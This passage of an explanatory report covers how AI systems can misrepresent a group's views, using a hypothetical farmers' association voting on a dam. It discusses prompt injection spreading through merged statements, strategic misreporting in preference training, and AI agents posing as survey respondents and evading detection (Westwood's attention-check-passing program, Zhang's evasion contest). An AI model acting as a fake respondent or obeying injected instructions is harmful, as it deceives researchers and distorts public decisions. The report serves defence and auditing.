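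Another option is to limit how far an injected instruction can spread. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, writing a statement for each table, and then merging the statements in stages. People could check the text at each stage, and an injected instruction would at first reach only one table. It could still spread if the model copied it into that table's statement.

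Merging contributions in stages can also erase a minority's view. If the 1,200 farmers were split at random into 120 tables of ten, the 360 who support the dam would have a majority at only about six tables. If each table passed on only its majority view, the supporters' view would almost disappear after the first stage. Each table should therefore report how many people held each view as well as its statement.

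### Contributors who exaggerate

A contributor can also distort the result by overstating a real opinion. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three people rate a response from 0 to 10. Two rate it 6. The third thinks it deserves a 3, which would make the average 5, but reports 0 to pull the average down to 4, closer to the result they want.

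If the combined result is the median rating, nobody can gain by misreporting their view, as long as people only want the result to be as close as possible to that view. Economists call such a rule strategyproof. For example, the median of 3, 6 and 6 is 6, and it stays at 6 if the person who gave the 3 changes it to a 0.

This works because the ratings lie along a single line. Choosing between several statements is harder. Suppose 100 farmers vote on three statements: "build the dam", "build a smaller reservoir" and "build nothing". The dam gets 38 votes, building nothing gets 37 and the smaller reservoir gets 25. If the 25 who voted for the reservoir prefer building nothing to building the dam, two of them can pretend "build nothing" is their first choice, and it wins by 39 votes to 38.

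A different voting rule would stop this trick but allow others. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, covers any rule that accepts every possible ranking, picks one winner from three or more options, and lets each option win in some circumstances. If nobody can ever gain by misreporting their ranking under such a rule, the rule must be a dictatorship, meaning that it always follows the same person's ranking.

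The theorem means that an operator can't promise to remove every incentive to lie just by choosing a better voting rule. In the Habermas Machine, a member who wanted to defeat a rival statement could write an opinion that makes the system predict a low ranking for it. Votes can still be useful, since people often don't know enough about the other votes to manipulate the result.

The operator can also influence a vote by adding near-copies of a candidate. In another example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant and 48% an Indian one. When someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options, each gets 26% of first choices and the Indian restaurant wins. Two nearly identical drafts of an anti-dam statement could split the opponents' vote in the same way. Some voting rules prevent this, including the Schulze method, which the Habermas Machine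 can use.

### One strategic rater in preference training

Exaggeration can do even more damage when developers use people's preferences to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single rater who strategically misreports their preferences can make the result of one recent method almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

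The proof uses a rater who strongly disagrees with everyone else, and a feature of the outputs that nobody cares about, including this rater. By pretending to care about the feature a great deal, the rater gains far more influence over the trained model than by reporting honestly. The other raters have no reason to express a view on the feature, so their answers don't counteract this.

Using the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, the researchers also showed that with $k$ raters, any fully strategyproof method, meaning one that gives raters no incentive to lie, can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction. They propose taking the median of the raters' estimated preferences, which leaves little to gain from lying and approaches the best result as the data grow, but only under extra assumptions about the available choices.

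These cases show that many honest raters aren't always enough protection when a system adds up how strongly people claim to feel. But they are worst cases, and they concern training, so they don't predict what one dishonest farmer could do to the consultant's prompt.

A simpler remedy is to stop asking how strongly people feel. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez et al., 2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, a system that reduces each person's preferences to a yes-or-no vote on each question is strategyproof. A farmer who mildly supports the dam then counts the same as one who is desperate for it, so exaggerating achieves nothing. But the association would not know how strongly people feel, which matters if most supporters are lukewarm and the 30 tenants stand to lose their livelihoods.

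### Contributors who multiply themselves

Even when every entry counts equally, people who submit several have more influence than people who submit one. For example, among 100 farmers with the association's usual views, 30 support the dam, 55 oppose it and 15 are undecided. In this example, every supporter rates the dam 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, every undecided farmer rates it 5 and every opponent rates it 1. The table shows the effect of adding duplicate entries from supporters.

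| Duplicates added | Support | Oppose | Undecided | Average rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 (30%) | 55 (55%) | 15 (15%) | 4.0 | 1 |
| 11 | 41 (37%) | 55 (49.5%) | 15 (14%) | 4.5 | 5 |
| 26 | 56 (44.4%) | 55 (43.7%) | 15 (12%) | 5.0 | 5 |
| 41 | 71 (50.4%) | 55 (39%) | 15 (11%) | 5.5 | 9 |

With 11 duplicates, opponents no longer have a majority. With 26, supporters become the largest camp, and with 41 they become a majority. The median, which worked well against exaggeration, does badly against duplicates, jumping from 1 to 9 while the average rises by only 1.5 points. Switching from averages to medians therefore solves the problem of exaggeration but may make the problem of duplicates worse.

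Much larger attempts have already happened. In 2023 the UK government consulted the public on smoking and youth vaping, including restrictions on disposable vapes. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a report on a study in the journal *Tobacco Control*, the health department classed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as coming from bots. Nearly all of these answered only three multiple-choice questions, and over 99.9% opposed the restrictions.

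The department excluded the responses it classified as coming from bots. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) quotes a newspaper report that 79.6% of the remaining responses supported the plans on disposable vapes. If everyone had answered that question, counting the bots would have cut support to about 19%. The ban went ahead. The researchers could not verify the department's classification or find out who had sent the responses.

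Those responses were easy to spot because they were so alike. A language model can give 26 invented farmers different reasons, and another model may then count those reasons as 26 independent views. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) asked models to count the distinct opinions in a passage, and they tended to count too many because they counted reworded opinions as new ones. On the 47 passages that all 12 models got wrong, 71.5% of the errors were overcounts.

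Merging similar texts isn't a good solution either, because 30 real supporters may all want the dam for the same reason, and merging would count them as one person. The operator should count people and reasons separately. If 20 members sign the same campaign letter, they are 20 supporters, but the letter's claim about how many farms would flood is one piece of evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) shows in a simulation how quickly a combined judgement gets worse when a system treats repeated reports from one source as independent.

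Social choice researchers call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can benefit from taking part under several names. A plain headcount doesn't meet this standard, so it needs proof that each contributor is a different member, such as the one-use codes described earlier. Drawing contributors at random from the membership list also works, because invented farmers wouldn't be on the list.

### Counting first and writing second

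An operator can give a model all the opinions and ask for a statement, or can count the stances first and have the model write a statement based on the count. The first approach often gets the majority wrong even without an attack. By Gudiño and colleagues' rule, 56% to 63% of unattacked statements from the three models they report on got the majority wrong, as did 56% of the Habermas Machine's. That comparison is a little unfair to the Habermas Machine, which is designed to find common ground rather than report the majority's position. But someone who reads its statement as a report of what most people think would often be misled.

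*Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) makes a general case for reading sources and combining their conclusions in separate steps. When a model reads many sources at once, it becomes hard to trace which source led to which conclusion, a few informative sources can get lost among many uninformative ones, and the model gives an answer even when the evidence doesn't support one. The paper recommends having a model read each source separately and record its conclusion, reliability, reasons and origin. A fixed formula then combines the records and is allowed to return no conclusion.

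A model that reads each source separately cannot reason across them. One farmer may write that the dam is acceptable if the lower fields stay dry, and another that a lower dam wall would keep them dry. A model that reads both could propose the lower wall as common ground, but a system that reduces each statement to "undecided" would miss it. Wu accepts that reading everything together is better when the sources are few, similar and uncontested.

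Counting first also depends on labelling each opinion correctly. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) had three models label the stance of tweets about abortion. By the true labels, 67.5% of the tweets were against abortion, but one model labelled only 27.9% that way and the other two 43.9%. All three labelled some of the opposing tweets as neutral. If a model underestimated the farmers' opposition by the same proportion as the two more accurate models, it would report 36% against the dam instead of 55%, and recounting its labels would give the same wrong figure.

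The association can avoid most of this error by having members tick "support", "oppose" or "undecided" themselves and then explain their reasons in writing. Ordinary software, rather than a language model, can count the ticks, so an order hidden in someone's reasons can't change the percentages, though it could still change the wording of the statement. In the calculator experiment, 29.6% of statements changed stance even though the model had a tool for counting. The software should therefore print the percentages next to the statement, so that anyone can check whether they match.

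Writing the reasons well is a separate difficulty. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarize 1,000 opinions at a time, and every model was worse at representing people who thought their own view was in the minority. *When Models Disagree* (2026) found, using 1,260 public comments on a US food rule, that different models can produce summaries that are each coherent but conflict with each other. The consultant could have a model summarize the supporters, opponents and undecided members separately, so that the 660 opponents' reasons don't take space from those of the 360 supporters. Running a second model on the same members' comments would show which points depend on the choice of model, and the members can rate the drafts.

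The operator can also produce several statements instead of one. Pol.is, an online platform, has participants vote on each other's short statements and groups people who vote alike, which makes disagreements visible. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) describes a system that writes a set of statements and aims to represent groups in proportion to their size. In a set of ten statements for the farmers, about three would represent supporters, five or six opponents, and one or two undecided members. The 30 tenants, at 2.5% of the membership, would probably get none, so the association would have to reserve one for them.

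## Checking the finished portrayal with the group

The portrayal is a prediction about people who may disagree with it, even if the operator counts the answers and words the statement well. The association can check it in four steps: ask a new random sample of members the same question, show members the portrayal, rerun the system with each source removed in turn, and publish the result with a way to object. The association has to ask the question before showing the portrayal, because members who have just read that most farmers support the dam may answer differently.

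### Asking a fresh sample the same question

The auditor draws names at random from the whole membership list and uses exactly the wording and answer options that the system used. Suppose 50 farmers answer, and 15 of them (30%) support the dam. The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{50}} \approx 0.13$$

so support in the whole association is probably between 17% and 43%. That is enough to refute a portrayal of 60%. It isn't enough to refute a portrayal of 40%, which is inside the range.

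To catch smaller errors, the auditor has to work out the sample size in advance. If the portrayal gives a share $p_0$ and the true share is $p_1$, the number of answers needed is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so four out of five such samples would detect the error. In a small association, each answer covers a noticeable part of the membership, so the auditor can divide $n$ by $1+(n-1)/1200$.

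| Portrayal | Truth | Answers needed | Corrected for 1,200 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% support | 30% | 20 | 20 |
| 50% support | 30% | 47 | 45 |
| 40% support | 30% | 181 | 157 |
| 35% support | 30% | 698 | 441 |
| 49% oppose | 55% | 543 | 374 |

The last row shows the small distortion that lets the dam's sponsor say most farmers don't oppose the dam. Detecting this distortion would require answers from almost a third of the association's members.

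These numbers apply when the auditor compares a sample with a fixed published figure. Comparing two samples, for example to see whether opinion has changed since an earlier survey, takes more people because chance affects both. To tell 30% from 40% with the same power, the auditor would need 358 people in each sample, according to MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*.

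A large sample doesn't help if some groups are much more likely to reply than others. Suppose the association writes to all 1,200 members, and half of the opponents reply but only a quarter of everyone else. The 465 replies would show 71% against the dam, with a margin of about 3 points, when the true figure is 55%. It would be better to pick 250 names and spend the money on reminders, phone calls and visits. The auditor should try to ask all 30 tenants.

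Once 157 randomly chosen members have answered the dam question, their answers are better evidence than the portrayal, so it's unclear why the association needs the model at all. Using the model saves money only if it answers many questions and members check just a few of the answers. If the operator publishes 40 portrayals a year and 10 are badly wrong, a random sample of five has a 78% chance of including at least one of those 10. The operator shouldn't know in advance which five the auditor will pick.

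### Showing members the portrayal

A portrayal can have the right percentages and still give reasons that no farmer would recognize. To check the reasons, someone has to show the portrayal to members. That person should ask members how well each statement captures their own view rather than the group's, because few members know what the other 1,199 think.

*Generative Social Choice*, which Fish, Gölz and colleagues first released in 2023, is a good model for this. They tested their system on abortion policy in August 2024:

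1. A sample of 100 US residents, balanced by gender and past vote, described their views in writing and rated five example statements on a seven-level scale from "very poorly" (0) to "exceptionally" (6).
2. GPT-4o used each person's answers and ratings to predict how that person would rate a new statement.
3. The system looked for a statement that 20 people would all rate highly, added it to the set and put those 20 people aside. It repeated this until it had five statements.
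4. A new sample of 100 residents rated the five statements, mixed in with five from a simpler method.

The ratings in step 2 worked as preference examples for one person at a time. The researchers hid one of each person's five ratings and had the model predict it from the other four. The predictions were off by 0.93 levels on average. When two real ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

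The procedure aims for a property called balanced justified representation. Let $n$ be the number of people and $k$ the number of statements, and match each person $i$ to one statement $w(i)$, with equal numbers of people for each. Write $u_i$ for person $i$'s ratings. The set fails if there is a group $S$, a missing statement $a$ and a rating level $\theta$ such that

$$|S| \ge \frac{n}{k}, \qquad u_i(a) \ge \theta \quad\text{and}\quad u_i(w(i)) < \theta \quad\text{for everyone in } S$$

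If a group is large enough to deserve its own statement, and every member rates their assigned statement below some level, there should be no other statement that all of them would rate at that level or higher. The researchers proved that their procedure meets this standard when the model makes perfect predictions and writes perfect drafts, which it doesn't do in practice.

In the new sample, 84 of the 100 people said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". These results slightly overstate how well the system did, because the researchers assigned the statements after seeing people's ratings, choosing the assignment with the highest average. The 84 is also less impressive when compared with a simpler method, which gave GPT-4o everyone's answers and asked for five statements. Under the same scoring, 78 people gave their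 statement from that method one of the top two ratings, and three rated it below "well".

The largest overlooked group had five people. They gave top marks to a statement missing from the set, which called for criminalizing abortion in all cases, and lower marks to the statements assigned to them. The set would have failed only if an overlooked group had at least 20 people. With ten statements for 1,200 farmers, that threshold would be 120 people. Lowering it to 30 to protect the 30 tenants would take 40 statements.

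In 2025, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia published *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, a follow-up to *Generative Social Choice*. Its system, PROSE, works within a word limit and gives each opinion space in proportion to its support. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would be misleading.

The follow-up also proves a weaker guarantee for when the model makes mistakes. Suppose its predicted ratings are off by up to $\beta$ levels, its drafts fall short by up to $\delta$ levels, and it finds statements with only a fraction $\gamma$ of the supporters it could have found. A group may then end up $2\beta+\delta$ levels below what it could have had, and must be $1/\gamma$ times as large to have any guarantee. (The full result also covers mistakes about length.) With $\beta=\delta=1$ and $\gamma=0.8$, the farmers' threshold would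 rise from 120 to 150, and even groups that large could end up three levels below what they could have had. That is a weak guarantee on a six-level scale, although the system did much better in simulations.

Boehmer and colleagues tried PROSE on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on 41 residents' suggestions for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. PROSE's average ratings were 3.4 to 3.9 out of 6, compared with 2.5 to 3.3 for the four alternatives. The gain was larger for the worst-served quarter of people, whose ratings reached about 3 at best, compared with 2 to 2.8 under the alternatives. But all the ratings came from GPT-4o, because the researchers couldn't ask the original reviewers. These 2025 results are useful for developing a system, but they can't replace the 2024 test with real people.

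### Whether minorities recognize themselves

Averages can hide a small group's complaint. If 1,170 farmers rate a statement 5 out of 5 and the 30 tenants rate it 1, the average is 4.9.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* describes the largest of these studies. The researchers asked 3,000 people in the US for written opinions, 300 on each of ten questions, and five models produced 750 summaries from batches of different sizes. Another 4,500 people judged the summaries. Each judge wrote an opinion on the question before reading the summary, then rated how well the summary represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was suitable for making policy. The farmers' auditor should also ask for people's opinions first, because this makes it harder for a fluent text to change what they say they think.

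The researchers trained a small model on these judgements to imitate the judges, then had it score summaries from 18 language models. The scores improved as the number of opinions in a batch rose to about 100, then levelled off. Giving a language model 1,000 of the farmers' comments at once may therefore be no better than giving it 100.

The study identified minorities in two ways, using 1,000 further opinions on each of two questions. For people who thought their own view was in the minority, the shortfall mentioned earlier was up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1 on the question about tariffs, and about 0.02 on the question about how AI changes people's lives. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, whether or not the people who wrote them thought they were in the minority. Those opinions scored about 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Random groups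 of the same size differed by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the gaps.

Fewer than one in ten of these people were in both minorities. Someone may feel alone while holding a common view, or hold a popular position for a rare reason. An auditor who looks only at the farmers who support the dam would miss an opponent whose reason is a family grave in the valley. The reviewers should therefore say whether they think most members disagree with them, and whether the statement leaves out their main reason.

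The gaps are modest, and the scores came from the trained model rather than people. Its ratings correlated with human judges' ratings at about 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the best general-purpose model in the same comparison. That is still far too low for the model to replace asking people, so the tenants should judge the farmers' statement themselves.

### Removing one source at a time

Members can say that a portrayal is wrong, but they usually can't say which input made it wrong. To find out, the auditor removes everything from one source, such as a survey, a website, a supplier or a single contributor, then reruns the system and measures the change.

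Suppose the model sees 60 individual answers from five sources and, to keep the arithmetic simple, reports the share of supporters among them.

| Source removed | Answers from it | Supporters among them | Support reported without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 40% |
| Random sample by post | 25 | 8 | 46% |
| Interviews at the annual meeting | 12 | 4 | 42% |
| Web form open to anyone | 10 | 10 | 28% |
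| Tenants' answers | 5 | 0 | 44% |
| Supplier's phone survey | 8 | 2 | 42% |

Removing the web form changes the result most, and all ten of its answers favour the dam, so the auditor should call the people named on the form. But removing the postal sample, the best source in the bank, also moves the figure by six points. A large change therefore shows that the portrayal depends on a source, but not that the source is false.

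If a real model's results typically vary by 4 points between identical runs, the auditor could average 20 runs for each row. Differences between rows would then have a standard error of about 1.3 points. The whole table would take 120 runs, which requires little compute.

Removing sources one at a time can fail to reveal a falsehood that several of them contain. If the attacker had split the ten false supporters equally between two web forms, removing either form would lower support only to 35%, while removing both would lower it to 28%. The auditor should therefore also remove answers in larger groups, such as everything that arrived in one week or uses similar wording. In a system with retrieval, the next-best match will replace a removed entry, and it may be another false entry from the same person. Running the test both with and without a replacement would reveal this.

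No study seems to have tried this on a group-preference system. The nearest published example comes from ordinary surveys. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) asked people how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people surveyed in person. When the researchers dropped answers that looked AI-written, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and its difference from the in-person average was no longer statistically significant. The topic probably made the effect unusually large, since people who use AI to complete surveys are likely to approve of doing so.

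### Fake answers to the check itself

Anyone who can put false examples into the bank may also try to put false answers into the survey that checks it. If 47 of 157 sampled farmers support the dam, adding 27 fake supporters would raise support from 30% to 40%, and a portrayal that falsely shows 40% support would appear to pass.

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) showed how convincing such answers can be. Westwood built a program that gives a language model an invented identity, keeps track of its earlier answers, and types with plausible mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are questions researchers use to catch careless people and simple bots. It cost about 5 cents per survey, while a typical survey might pay $1.50. Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents could have changed which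 candidate was leading in each of seven national polls, with about 1,600 respondents each, from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign.

Westwood didn't put fake respondents into those polls, and *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that doing so would be much harder than Westwood's paper implies. The reply distinguishes between people who get help from a chatbot, programs that complete a survey when given a link, and programs that join a survey company's panel and pass its checks for months. Westwood demonstrated only the second. The journal PNAS, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents, and another used to advise it.

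The evidence on how often this happens is mixed, and the rate depends heavily on the platform used to recruit respondents. A Prolific-funded study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% on Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Westwood objected that outsiders can't test Prolific's detection tool. Zhang and colleagues used tests first tried on 211 people in person, 2.4% of whom failed at least one. Across seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. Prolific's rate wasn't significantly different from the rate in person.

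Zhang and colleagues also invited experts to build programs that could escape detection. Their tests caught every program whose designer hadn't seen the tests, but never caught the finished program of one designer who had full knowledge of them. The researchers still found the result reassuring, because that program cost $6.23 per survey to run and the survey paid $1. That loss should deter the participants Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) describe in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, who use AI agents to earn a few dollars, but it wouldn't deter the dam's sponsor, who could run 27 fake farmers for about $170.

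The best remedy is to choose the respondents instead of letting them volunteer. Westwood thinks polls based on random addresses are probably immune, and an association can do even better by drawing names at random from its membership list and issuing the one-use codes described earlier. Detection tests also help, but someone who types unusually might fail them.

Real members could still paste in a chatbot's answer. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Asking about the dam with a tick-box paper form or a short phone call gives members less opportunity to do this than a text box does. Tenants who fear their landlords may prefer paper to a call.

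### Hand-picked reviewers and disputed leaders

An operator who can't fake members can still choose which real ones to ask. A panel looks convincing if 16 of its 20 reviewers say they support the dam and agree with the portrayal. But if true support is 30%, a random panel of 20 would include at least 16 supporters less than once in 100,000 draws. The operator could make the selection less obvious by choosing a panel with the right mix of ages and crops, but only from people who came to the sponsor's open day.

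A public random draw prevents this, as it does for the examples. The operator should also publish how many people the draw selected, how many refused and who chose their replacements, because filling 15 places with convenient replacements after a fair draw produces another hand-picked panel. The operator needs to publish the pass mark before the review starts, so that it can't decide afterwards that 55% approval was enough.

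Approval by leaders is harder to handle because the leaders may be entitled to give it. If the board votes 7 to 2 for a statement that "our members back the dam", the operator should publish the vote under the board's name, separately from the members' answers. If rival factions both claim to lead the association, the operator should name both and not treat either one's approval as the group's.

Members also need a way to overrule a statement that their leaders like. For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on each other's statements as well as the system's. The organisers would adopt the system's set only if no participant's statement reveals a large group that the set overlooked. If the set has ten statements about the dam, 120 farmers could send it back by showing that they all rate a rival statement highly and all rate their assigned statements lower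 than that. This protects large minorities from the board, but it doesn't protect a smaller group like the tenants.

### When to report a view, and when to decline

The association should choose its rule before anyone runs the dam question. The thresholds here are judgement calls, and a council whose decision may flood people's farms could reasonably want stricter ones.

| What to publish | When |
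|---|---|
| The view, with its uncertainty | The fresh sample agrees with the portrayal within its margin. The leading answer has a clear lead in the sample, and stays ahead in at least 95% of the system's runs and after the removal of any one source. |
| Only the disagreement | The sample is sound, but the lead is within the margin of error, the leading answer changes between reasonable runs, or a large subgroup rejects the statement. |
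| Nothing in the group's name | Nobody can draw a fair sample, the fresh answers contradict the portrayal, the system does no better than a simple baseline on old questions, or the result depends on a source that nobody can verify. |

If the new answers contradict the portrayal, the association should withdraw it and publish the survey instead. If the result depends on an unverified source, the operator can remove that source and restart the checks.

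The rule applies to each claim separately. Suppose that 83 of 157 sampled farmers (53%) oppose the dam, 50 (32%) support it and 24 (15%) are undecided. Opponents lead by 21 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so the association can say that more members oppose the dam than support it. It can't yet say that most members oppose the dam, because the range for the opposition runs from about 46% to 60%. If the true figure is 55%, the association would need about 474 answers to have an 80% chance of showing a majority.

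The rule also applies to each subgroup. If nine of the 30 tenants reply, the association should give a figure for the membership but not for the tenants.

If the association declines, the dam's sponsor may offer a worse estimate instead. But trusting a model without fresh answers is a bad idea on a local question, because far fewer pollsters have asked about a dam in one valley than about the US president. Verasight, a polling firm that has a stake in the matter because it sells surveys of real people, tested simulated respondents against its own data. They reproduced overall partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions and failed on almost everything else. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* concludes that such results are "predictions, not measurements". An association that declines should still publish its reasons and any answers it has collected,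 as long as they don't identify anyone.

### Disclosure and objection

In 2026 a recent graduate published invented polls of American elections under the name Median. One showed Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, almost 12 points ahead. Bass cited it as a sign of momentum and deleted the post after the fraud came out, as Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) recounts. A disclosure wouldn't have stopped someone willing to invent a whole poll, but it can include details that outsiders can check. If the association says that its accountant wrote to 240 members, any of them can confirm it, and so can a journalist.

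A notice for the farmers might read like this:

> Members have not voted on the proposed dam. An AI model estimated that 34% of the association's 1,200 members support it, 50% oppose it and 16% are undecided, based on 60 members' answers to earlier questions about water and land. In 200 runs with different random selections of answers, estimated support was usually between 28% and 39%. Leaving out any one source changed it by 4 points at most. In May, the association's accountant put the same question to 240 members chosen at random. Of the 157 who replied, 32% supported the dam, 53% opposed it and 15% were undecided. Chance alone could move each figure by up to 7 points. More members oppose the dam than support it, but we do not know whether opponents are a majority. Only 9 of our 30 tenant farmers replied, so we give no figure for them. The water district paid for this work. The board supports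 the dam, and its statement is separate from this one. Members can object in writing to the association's lawyer until June 30, and may ask the lawyer to withhold their names. The lawyer will publish each objection with a reply. If 60 members ask for a vote, the association will hold one.

Objections should go to someone who didn't build the system and doesn't answer to the board. One well-founded objection can justify changing the text, such as a tenant pointing out that the summary never mentions eviction. Complaints about the percentages need new evidence, because the people who object may be as unrepresentative as the people who speak at public meetings, so the notice offers a vote once 60 members, or 5% of the association, ask for one.

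If an objection succeeds, the association has to tell everyone who received the original, starting with the council. It should keep the old version online with the correction attached, so anyone who has quoted the wrong figure can find out what changed.
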